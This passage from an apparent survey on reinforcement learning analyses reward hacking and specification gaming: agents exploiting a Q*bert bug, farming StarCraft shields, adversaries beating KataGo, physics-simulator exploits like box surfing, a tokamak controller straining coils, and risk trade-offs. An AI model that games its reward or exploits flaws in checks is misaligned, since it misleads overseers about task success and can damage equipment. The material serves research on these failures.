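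In the other strategy, the agent finished the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose quickly, reaching nearly a million points within the 25,000-step limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

The agent could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, even though all 30 used the same network and differed only in a random delay of up to 30 idle actions at the start. The best of the three main training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is consistent with a few very high scores and many low ones. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

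Even with so many failures, the run that exploited the bug averaged about 16 times the score of the next-best run. The case for luring enemies off the edge is weaker, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not compare it with a policy that keeps finishing levels. Luring enemies may be a local optimum, meaning no small change would improve it although a very different policy would score higher.

Neither strategy required a long wait for reward. Q*bert gives points for changing the colour of platforms, so an agent earns points throughout the first level on its way to the bug. It may then have found the right sequence of hops largely by luck.

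#### Does an evolution strategy count as reinforcement learning?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their networks with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. The program makes 798 copies of the current network and adds different random noise to the parameters of each one. Every copy plays one game. The program then ranks the copies by score and moves the parameters θ towards the 50 best:

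θ ← θ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here ε₁ is the noise that produced the best copy, ε₂ the noise that produced the second best, and so on. The weights w are larger for better copies, and σ sets the size of the noise.

This is a reinforcement learning problem, since an agent acts in an environment and tries to collect as much reward as it can. But the algorithm differs from those in the previous section because it has no value function and does not estimate which actions earned the points. It also has no discount factor, so points at step 20,000 count as much as points at step 20. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe evolution strategies both as a way to search for policies in reinforcement learning and as an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning algorithms.

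The two families are closely related, though. The paper also tests an evolution strategy from OpenAI and shows that it estimates the direction of improvement in the same way as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The main difference is that REINFORCE tries random actions, while the evolution strategy tries random changes to the whole network. The Q*bert result is therefore fair evidence that trial and error can discover a strange strategy from total scores alone, but it provides no evidence that temporal-difference learning or PPO would have found the same one.

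### StarCraft: farming shields and leaving the field

The two StarCraft II exploits came from a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. By default, the agents earn a shaping reward for damaging and killing enemies and a bonus for winning (*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019). *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021) lists the usual values as 1 point for each point of damage, 10 for each kill and 200 for a victory.

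In the first exploit, the benchmark designers' agents collected reward by repeatedly damaging the regrowing shields of one race, the Protoss, instead of killing its units. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same behaviour in agents trained with a different algorithm, the actor-critic method MA-Trace, and shows how the behaviour developed. These agents controlled three Stalkers, which can shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The intended strategy was to shoot, retreat when the Zealots came near, and shoot again.

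After brief training, the MA-Trace agents won almost every battle. Then their return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, because they had learned to keep the enemy Zealots alive and go on damaging them. MA-Trace mastered every other scenario in the set.

A team that is about to win can earn more reward by keeping the last enemy alive. Suppose that enemy is almost dead. Killing it now earns 10 points for the kill and 200 for the victory. If the agents keep it alive and earn x points of shield damage per step, their discounted return over unlimited time is x/(1 − γ), or 100x with MA-Trace's discount factor of 0.99. Farming the shield is therefore better than winning if it earns more than 2.1 points per step on average. The threshold is the same if the agents farm for a while and then kill the enemy, because each step of delay reduces the discounted value of the 210 points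 by 1 percent.

The behaviour is unintended and earns more reward than winning. It can last a whole battle, but it isn't a long plan, because every hit is rewarded immediately. The agents had also already learned the difficult part, shooting and retreating without getting caught, and only had to retreat for longer before shooting again. They faced some risk, since every Zealot they spared could still kill them.

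Dharna and colleagues mention that the designers patched the shield exploit, although the MA-Trace agents still found it two years after the benchmark came out. Replacing the shaping reward with the benchmark's other option, which gives 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, removes the reward for shield damage. But the second exploit, leaving the zone of control so that the game's built-in program did the fighting, appeared in runs without shaping.

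This exploit is a simple trick with a delayed reward, so counting the steps before the reward makes it look more impressive than it is. The agents earned nothing until the battle was over, but they only had to keep walking until they crossed a boundary. Units that move at random will sometimes do this by accident, and each time they do, their chance of winning goes up. Training doesn't have to find a particular sequence of actions, because many paths lead out of the zone and nothing the agents do afterwards matters. The intended strategy would have required several agents to learn precise control of their units and to coordinate their attacks.

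### Learned attacks on other programs

When an agent plays against an opponent, the opponent's weaknesses can serve as loopholes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents, called adversaries, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary learned. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but during training it could consult that network to see how KataGo would respond to a position.

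The adversary started with random parameters, so it would have lost nearly every game against full-strength KataGo and had little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum in which it first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then versions that searched further ahead. Its network also had to predict other features of the game, such as which player would own each point on the board at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost.

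Like AlphaGo, the adversary searched through possible continuations before each move. It used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies during the search, so its model of KataGo had the same flaw.

The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured a small corner and left some stones scattered through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed as if it had already won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the rules used for computer Go, the scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring its territory, so the adversary won. It beat KataGo 99.9 percent of the time when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. After Wang and colleagues changed KataGo to pass only when passing could not affect the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

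They repeated the training against this protected version, and the new adversary learned a more elaborate strategy. It draws KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo evaluates these groups so badly that it typically puts its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and it often detects that it is losing only one move before the capture.

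The table below gives the results of this "cyclic" attack against successive versions of KataGo. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so KataGo plays better with more visits per move. With 4,096 visits per move, the original version was already much stronger than the best human players.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, protected against early passing | No search | First cyclic adversary | 100% of 1,048 games |
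| Original, protected against early passing | 4,096 | First cyclic adversary | 95.7% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | First cyclic adversary | 82% of 50 games |
| Original | 10,000,000 | First cyclic adversary | 72% of 50 games |
| May 2023, trained against the attack | 32 | First cyclic adversary | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023, trained against the attack | 4,096 | Same adversary after more training | 47% |
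| May 2023, trained against the attack | 100,000 | Same adversary after more training | 17.5% of 40 games |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | New cyclic adversary | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Another new cyclic adversary | 56% |

As a defence, KataGo began in December 2022 to start 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This stopped the existing adversary, but the adversary regained much of its strength with further training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the source of the last two rows, found that new versions of the attack still worked after the developer had added more examples to KataGo's training, although they were harder to learn and less reliable.

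The adversary loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough that a Go expert on the team learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, the expert beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 percent of the time, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones.

KataGo's developers did not intend this weakness, but Wang and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and rewarded the adversary for winning by any legal means. The attack is therefore poor evidence that agents depart from their designers' goals. It is among the best available evidence that training can find long plans, because the adversary gets no reward for almost capturing the ring and has to play what would normally be losing Go until the capture comes. Games can also be long. In one that Wang and colleagues picked at random, KataGo's estimate of its chances was still swinging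 wildly between moves 248 and 272, by which time the adversary had made more than 120 moves.

The adversary seems to have learned most of this plan in training rather than finding it by search during play. Wang and colleagues found that searching beyond 600 visits per move did not help the adversary and may have made it worse. Its estimate of its chances of winning also changed much more gradually during a game than KataGo's did, as one would expect if training had passed the value of the final capture back to earlier positions.

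An earlier attack of the same kind needed much less planning. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to control simulated humanoid robots in contests against opponents that had learned through self-play. The adversaries won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. The opponent's network received these movements as numbers describing the adversary's body, and its activity was very different from when it faced a normal player. Wang and colleagues point out that an adversary can often win such contests by causing only small changes in its opponent's actions. Simulated humanoids fall over easily, so the adversary does not need long preparation. As in Go, more training protected an opponent against one particular adversary, but Gleave and colleagues could then train another that beat it.

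### Ranking the cases by steps before reward

The next table orders the cases by how long the agent had to act before it received any of the task's own reward. It leaves out the humanoid contests, where the winning behaviour has no clear sequence of steps.

| Case | Before the first task reward | Help during training |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack, hallucinating the Oracle | Up to thousands of turns | Extra reward for game messages, including ones about kills and corpses |
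| Go, capturing the ring | A whole game, with over 120 of the adversary's own moves in one example | Weak early opponents, search and side predictions |
| StarCraft, leaving the field | A whole battle, although only the walk out matters | None needed, since random movement can cross the boundary |
| Q*bert, scoring bug | A few hops, with points throughout the first level | The game's own points |
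| Q*bert, luring enemies off the edge | A few hops, then one kill per cycle | The game's own points, and episodes that continue after a death |
| StarCraft, farming shields | The time it takes to get within range and shoot | Reward for every hit |

The order changes if all reward counts, including the extra reward for NetHack messages. The NetHack agent then drops from the top of the table to near the bottom, because it was collecting small rewards long before it met a yellow mold. The Go adversary moves into first place, but it had weak opponents to practise on and a search that could use KataGo's own network. Only the StarCraft agent that left the field went a long time without reward and had no such help, and its strategy required only walking.

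## How do agents exploit physics, in simulators and in real machines?

The exploits in NetHack and StarCraft relied on rules that programmers wrote on purpose. Physics simulators have such rules too, but they also contain unintended errors, because a computer can only approximate how bodies move and collide. An agent that trains for millions of episodes can come across situations where the approximation is bad, and learn to seek them out if doing so increases its reward.

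### Why simulators can be exploited

Real motion is continuous, but a simulator moves objects in small time steps. Suppose each step is 0.01 seconds, and a small ball flies at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 centimetres thick. The ball travels 20 centimetres per step, so it can be 5 centimetres in front of the wall at one step and 5 centimetres behind it at the next. A simulator that checks for collisions only at each step finds none, and the ball passes through the wall. This can happen at any speed above 10 metres per second. Some simulators prevent it by checking the whole path between steps, which takes more computing.

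The same jumps can create energy. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x, velocity v and a constant ω that is larger for stiffer springs. With a time step of h, the simplest way to update the position and velocity is

x′ = x + hv
v′ = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E

The simulated spring's energy grows at every step, whereas a real spring of this kind would keep its energy constant. With h = 0.01 and ω = 10, the energy grows by 1 percent per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after one second. An agent rewarded for jumping high could use this added energy to jump higher.

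Most simulators use a slightly better rule, which computes the new velocity first and then uses it to update the position. This stops the steady growth as long as hω stays below 2. Contacts can push hω above 2, because many simulators separate overlapping objects with a force like that of a very stiff spring. An agent that presses objects deep into each other may get back more energy than it put in, or push an object through a thin wall.

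Simulators also simplify materials. In *PGDG* (2026), a study of two-armed robots that handle objects, the most common failure on the real robot was unexpected slipping. The simulator treated a cardboard object as rigid, but real cardboard dents and its edges become rounded with wear, which reduces grip.

Designers include other impossible forces on purpose. Pushing a simulated agent across the floor with a force that has no physical source is much easier than modeling legs and feet. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents moved this way, and they eventually used the force in a way their designers had not foreseen.

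### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. The arena held randomly placed walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents could move, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

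Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square received −10. Agents earned nothing for touching or moving objects.

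The agents trained with PPO and self-play, and six strategies appeared one after another. The figures below come from the paper, except that the last figure and the column on surprise are based on Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Team | Games played before it appeared | Did it surprise the designers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Few | No |
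| Building forts from boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million | No |
| Using ramps to climb into the forts | Seekers | About 100 million | No |
| Moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million | No |
| Riding a box to the fort ("box surfing") | Seekers | About 380 million | Yes |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | About 458 million | Yes |

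The designers hoped that competition would teach the agents to use objects as tools, so they wanted behaviour like building forts and using ramps, although they never rewarded it directly. They expected the contest to end once the hiders had locked the ramps away. They neither intended nor foresaw box surfing. They also didn't foresee the hiders' response to it, but that response used the locks as intended.

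To surf, a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp at the edge of the arena, climbs the ramp onto the box, grabs the box and moves. The box carries the seeker to the hiders' fort, and the seeker jumps in. This works because the game's "move" action applies a force to the agent's body whether or not the agent is on the ground. Grabbing ties the agent to the box, so the same force moves both. A real person standing on a crate cannot slide it along by pulling on it, because their feet push back as hard as their hands pull.

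This loophole therefore came from a rule about movement that was harmless until an agent stood on something it could grab. It was not a numerical error, so smaller time steps would not have closed it.

Box surfing is better evidence of planning than most game exploits. The seekers lost 1 point per step until one of them saw a hider, so fetching the box, climbing the ramp and riding across the arena brought no extra reward. The whole sequence had to fit into 144 steps. But a seeker that fell off its box could try again, and the seekers had already learned the component skills of dragging objects and climbing ramps through self-play.

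Even so, the seekers needed roughly 270 million more games to discover box surfing after the hiders began locking the ramps away. When Baker and colleagues removed the random walls and left the other settings alone, only the first four strategies appeared, not box surfing. The movement rule had not changed, and the hiders still built forts and locked the ramps, so surfing would presumably have helped the seekers there too. When training used batches a quarter of the usual size or smaller, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps away.

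#### Other exploits and their patches

The agents also found three tricks outside the six strategies. One appeared in early versions, where the playing area had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders always won by picking up a wall and running backwards with it for ever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's announcement, reports instead that the hiders ran away with a box, and only in rare cases. The designers stopped this by putting walls around the arena and adding the penalty for leaving it.

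Both teams then learned to exploit the walls. The hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. These tricks depended on errors in how the simulator handled contact. In a simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues penalised agents for leaving or for taking objects outside. They did not patch box surfing, and reported it as the fifth stage of the contest. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the six strategies.

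Another variant produced an unintended strategy that involved no physics error. The hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food. The hiders surprised them by using the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Unlike box surfing, this trap would still work in a perfect simulator, because one real body can push another into a corner and block the way out.

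### A humanoid that glides on its hips

It is harder to say whether the next case involved a bug. Researchers often test algorithms by having a simulated humanoid run forward as fast as it can. The simulator normally ends the episode when the torso drops below a set height. This saves computation and helps with credit assignment, because a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor would otherwise collect penalties that obscure the value of its good steps.

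Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that looks for many different gaits instead of one best gait. It sorts gaits by how much of the time each foot touches the ground:

m = (1/T) Σₜ δ(sₜ)

T is the number of steps in the episode, and δ is 1 when the foot is on the ground and 0 otherwise. The method tries to find the fastest gait for each combination of values for the two feet.

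Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that when they removed the height limit, the humanoid fell over at once and used its hips to propel itself along the ground, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the floor. Batra's group had assumed that a ground-contact value near 0 for both feet was impossible, since a walker has to put its feet down.

The method uses PPO to improve the gaits, and an evolution strategy to steer the search towards kinds of gait that its collection lacks. Dharna and colleagues trace the method to novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being new, although this method also rewards speed. It could have kept the hip glide because it differed from the other gaits, so the result isn't evidence that an agent rewarded only for speed would have learned to glide rather than run. With the usual height limit, no agent could have learned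 the glide, because the episode would have ended as soon as the humanoid fell.

Whether a real robot could glide like this depends on how accurately the simulator models friction between hips and floor. In a similar case, which Krakovna and colleagues count as a simulator bug, a walking robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An evolutionary algorithm also found a way for a six-legged robot to flip upside down and move quickly without using its feet.

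### Fireballs that vanish

Some researchers train agents inside a neural network that has learned to imitate an environment. The network's mistakes become part of the simulated physics. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *World Models* with a task from the shooting game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs. The agent earned 1 point for every step it survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

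Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress the images and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the game predicted by the second network, using an evolution strategy, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues did for Q*bert.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters sometimes never fired. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why they were easy to find. The controller could reach situations unlike those in the recorded games, where the predictions were poor. It also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which is like letting a player read the game's memory.

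Their remedy was to make the predictions more random, by raising a setting called the temperature, so that no trick would work reliably.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At the temperature in the first row, the monsters failed to fire no matter what the controller did, so it could score well in the predicted game without discovering anything. The vanishing fireballs are much better evidence of discovery, because the controller had to move in a particular way to make them vanish. The highest temperature made the predicted game so hard that the controller learned less.

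A learned simulator can become more accurate and still produce policies that fail. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a published neural network that imitates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained policies inside 33 versions of this simulator, then tested them in a separate physics model. Eighteen of the versions were copies of the published network that Singh had trained a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

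The simulators that Singh trained from scratch did even worse, and every one produced policies that made the robot fall over or stand still. The simulators' training data contained no falls. A fall happens in such a simulator only when the network predicts one, so an agent may never learn that a movement would topple the robot.

One defence is to train several predictors and subtract their disagreement from the reward, which discourages the agent from entering uncertain situations. Singh found that disagreement ranked the errors well but badly understated their size. Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate. These results show that accuracy can be a poor guide, but they don't show how often this happens, because Singh tested only one robot with one gait and used no real hardware.

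### Strained coils in a fusion machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold very hot plasma in place for fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained controllers in a simulator and then ran them on a tokamak in Lausanne with no further training. The controllers set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second.

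The designers knew the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they used penalties and ended episodes early to keep the agent out of those conditions. They also varied plasma properties they could not know exactly, and ended episodes that broke operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, later described an unwanted strategy in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. The controller kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Human engineers knew not to use the coils this way, but nothing in training had taught the agent this. The physicists in Lausanne were surprised that the method worked at all, and asked the team not to use it again in case something broke. The team removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained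 it, and the new controller worked without the strain.

This strategy worked on the real machine because the magnetic fields from those coils stabilise the plasma in reality as well as in the simulator. Degrave and colleagues' simulator modelled the plasma and the electric currents, and a strategy can look good in such a model even if it would wear out the metal around the plasma. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in such cases is a false assumption about the task, and that simulator bugs are only one source of false assumptions. Their hypothetical example is a traffic-control system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

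The tokamak case is weaker evidence about planning and risk management. The coils act on the plasma almost at once, so the agent did not need a long plan. It had no measure of the danger of breaking the machine, so it did not weigh that danger against the reward.

Dharna and colleagues retell an older experiment that ran on real hardware from the start. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to set the switches on a circuit board, and scored each circuit on how well it produced a steady wave of 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such a circuit normally needs to keep time. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. These waves looked steady enough during the 2 milliseconds that were scored. The experiment used evolution,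 not reinforcement learning, but the result is a warning for both because hardly any circuit simulator would include the other computers in the room.

### What survives on a real robot

A strategy that depends on a simulator bug cannot succeed on a real machine, but it can do harm if tried there. The robot in *Into My Arms* (2026) learned bed-to-wheelchair transfers in simulation. The simulator held the wheelchair fixed, and some policies learned to push hard against it to help with the placement. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. The designers enlarged the shape that the simulator used to detect collisions with the chair, so the real robot no longer touched it.

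In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a policy for a robotic fish commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The simulator used a model of water that took little compute and was roughly right for moderate swimming motions but unreliable beyond them. The paper's explanation is that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". To prevent this, the researchers let the policy adjust only a handful of swimming parameters, which limited it to motions the model described well. They never ran the unconstrained policy on the fish, and they say that their experiments do not prove the general explanation.

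Few studies test a known exploit on hardware, because researchers do not want to break their robots. Most evidence about which exploits still work on real machines therefore comes from policies that their designers thought were sound. One such policy, in *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), turned a cube to a target position. For sharp turns, it learned to pivot the cube on one corner, often using the edge of the robot's wrist housing. It succeeded in 99.2 percent of simulated attempts but only 19 of 25 real ones, and the real attempts took three times as many steps on average.

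Real cubes do pivot on their corners, so this was not a bug in the sense that box surfing was. But small errors in the contact geometry or in the robot's estimate of the cube's position could make the manoeuvre fail. The polystyrene cube's corners also wore down during the tests. The policy often recovered by trying a slightly different movement, so the strategy still worked, but more slowly and less reliably.

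Designers can make fragile tricks less rewarding by varying the physics during training, as Degrave and colleagues did with the plasma. A trick that works only at one exact level of friction, for example, will then fail in most episodes. But it matters what they vary: the hide-and-seek designers varied the walls, boxes and team sizes, but the movement rule that allowed box surfing stayed the same in every game. Removing some of that variety made box surfing less likely to appear.

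*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, argues that adding realistic constraints to a simulator can prevent an agent from exploring enough to learn. It also points out that simulators compute physics differently, so measurements used to match one simulator to a robot may not carry over to another. These differences suggest an easy check for physics exploits, because a strategy that relies on one simulator's errors will often fail in a second simulator.

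Training directly on a robot avoids simulator errors, but the policy may still not transfer to another robot. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a robot platform that can run learning experiments for weeks, and reports that small differences between two robot bodies measurably changed performance. An agent that learns by trial and error can also break its robot, so the platform has a protective reflex, triggered by high electric current, to prevent damage while the agent explores.

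## How do agents weigh extra reward against the risk of failure?

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. A policy that earns 200 half the time and nothing otherwise is rated the same as one that earns 100 every time. An agent trained this way therefore avoids danger only to the extent that danger lowers its expected return. If a robot breaks itself, the damage may be expensive for its owners, but it affects training only if it lowers the return. The CoastRunners boat kept circling while it was on fire because it lost less reward from the fire than it gained from the targets.

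### Flying low for extra reward

Suppose an agent flies an aircraft and can choose between two heights. Flying high is safe and earns a reward of 1 per step. Flying low earns 1.5 per step, but each step has a probability p of causing a crash, which ends the episode and incurs a penalty C. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

Flying high forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value V of flying low satisfies

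V = 1.5 − pC + 0.99(1 − p)V

because the agent collects 1.5, pays C with probability p, and continues only if it has not crashed. Solving for V gives

V = (1.5 − pC)/(0.01 + 0.99p)

This is more than 100 whenever

p < 0.5/(99 + C)

The 0.5 is the extra reward per step. The 99 is the discounted value of flying high from the next step onward, which the agent loses if it crashes. Ending the episode therefore acts as a penalty of 99 even when the designer sets no penalty. Adding an explicit penalty of 100 only about halves the highest crash risk worth taking.

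| γ | Penalty C | Flying low pays more if p is below | Steps until half of flights crash, at that p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.51% | 137 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.25% | 276 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.045% | 1,523 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.05% | 1,385 |

The last row shows that a higher discount factor makes the agent more careful, because a crash then destroys more future reward. A low one can make the agent reckless by the designer's own standards. For example, in flights of up to 1,000 steps with p = 0.4 percent and C = 0, flying high earns 1,000 points. Flying low earns 368 on average, and fewer than 2 percent of low flights reach the end. But with γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 100 for flying high and 107 for flying low, so training favours flying low.

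Ending the episode penalizes the agent only if it would otherwise have earned more reward. If the agent loses 1 point at every step until its aircraft reaches a target, and the discount factor is 0.99, never reaching the target gives a total discounted loss of 100. If crashing loses fewer points than that, the agent may learn to crash on purpose.

Designers usually set an explicit penalty as well. In simulated air combat, for example, an aircraft loses if it drops below a minimum altitude called the hard deck. But an agent can't learn from a large penalty for a rare accident until it has had the accident. If the crash penalty C is 10,000 points and the chance p of crashing on each step is 0.01 percent, the agent loses an average of 1 point per step to crashes, twice what it gains by flying low. After 5,000 steps of flying low, it still has a 61 percent chance of never having crashed, in which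 case it would estimate from its experience that flying low is worth 150.

### Walking along a cliff

Exploration is also risky, because a random action at the wrong moment can cause a crash. The standard example is cliff walking, a small grid where the agent starts in one bottom corner and has to reach the other. The squares between them are a cliff, so the shortest path runs along its edge. The agent loses 1 point for each move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start.

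In the usual version, the agent makes the move it rates best 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. Each step along the edge therefore has a 2.5 percent chance of taking it over the cliff. Because the agent has to pass ten cliff squares, it falls in more than one crossing in five.

Two common algorithms learn different paths here. Both estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in situation s and then continuing. Q-learning moves its estimate towards

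r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

which assumes that the agent will make the best possible move next. SARSA, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that it learns from, uses

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the move the agent actually makes next, random moves included. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Q-learning therefore learns the path along the edge, although the agent keeps falling off during training. SARSA counts the falls against the squares beside the cliff and learns a longer path further away. It earns more during training, even though Q-learning has found the path that would be best for an agent that never slipped.

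SARSA's caution comes from the noise in its own behaviour, not from a built-in preference for safety, and changes when that noise changes. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives estimated values for a different small grid, where going up from the starting square leads towards danger.

| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
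| SARSA, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |

Halving the exploration rate reversed SARSA's choice. If exploration decreases to zero in the right way, SARSA ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, so in the cliff task it would also switch to the path along the edge.

Like SARSA, PPO, which trained many of the agents in earlier sections, learns from the actions its policy takes. While the policy is still fairly random, staying away from the edge earns more reward on average, but this advantage shrinks as training makes the policy more predictable. The learned margin also suits only the disturbances that occurred in training, so an agent that never encountered gusts of wind has no reason to leave room for them. Varying the physics during training, as the tokamak researchers did, can widen the margin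 as well as discourage fragile tricks.

### Objectives that count risk

Designers who want more caution than the average return provides can change what training maximises. A simple risk-sensitive objective is

E[G] − λ · SD(G)

where G is the return, SD(G) is its standard deviation, and λ sets how heavily variation counts. Ordinary training sets λ to 0. In the flying example with p = 0.4 percent and C = 0, flying low has an average return of 107 and a standard deviation of about 44, while flying high always returns 100. Any λ above about 0.17 makes flying high the better policy.

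This formula penalises unusually good results as well as bad ones. Another common objective uses only the bad ones, for instance by averaging the worst tenth of returns. That average is about 19 for flying low and 100 for flying high, so flying high is now clearly the better choice. Both objectives still depend on the reward being right, so neither accounts for damage that the reward leaves out.

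### The worker who kept stopping a robot

Designers sometimes want an agent to cause accidents. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated factory worker to make a mobile delivery robot run into the worker, in order to find flaws in the robot's controller. The worker chose its walking speed and turning rate. The robot predicted the worker's path and steered to avoid a collision. In most set-ups, the robot also had a laser scanner that triggered an emergency stop when someone came within 1.25 or 2 metres.

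At each step, the worker earned a reward that stood for risk:

- between 100 and 200 for a collision, with more for higher speeds
- e⁻ᵈ, a number between 0 and 1, if the robot was moving at a distance of d metres without touching the worker
- 0 otherwise

An episode ended when the robot hit the worker or reached its destination, or after 30 seconds. Collisions that were the worker's fault, such as walking into a stationary robot, did not count.

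The worker often learned to avoid the collision. It walked in front of the robot, earned reward for being close, and triggered the emergency stop. Then it stepped out of the scanner's range so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. Sometimes this behavior stalled the simulation completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended the episode if the worker stayed in the scanner's range too long without a collision, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

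Huck and colleagues found no further cases of the loop after changing the reward. The worker now earned nothing until the last step, when it received the highest risk score it had reached during the episode, so many near misses were worth no more than the closest one. Average running times fell by between 19 and 61 percent, depending on the set-up. Agents trained with the new reward were also better at finding flaws, causing more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 comparisons, against 19 with the original reward.

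The original reward had the same structure as the flying example, but the designers wanted the opposite behaviour. A collision ended the episode and with it the flow of small rewards, which made the outcome that Huck and colleagues wanted less attractive. It is uncertain whether the loop earned more than trying for a collision would have. Huck and colleagues do not report the discount factor or the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, even an endless run of near misses would be worth less than 100, so a certain, immediate collision would earn more. But the robot was built to avoid people, so an attempt at a collision could fail. The loop may have had the higher expected return, or it may have been a local optimum that the agent reached first because near misses are easier to find.

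Huck and colleagues tested only one robot and do not claim that their findings hold generally. Still, their results show that the term "risk-seeking" can mislead, since rewarding risk produced an agent that preferred many moderate risks to one serious accident.

### Overbets in poker

Researchers can compare how agents and human experts handle risk by having them play each other. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, defeated four top professionals in 2017 over 20 days and 120,000 hands.

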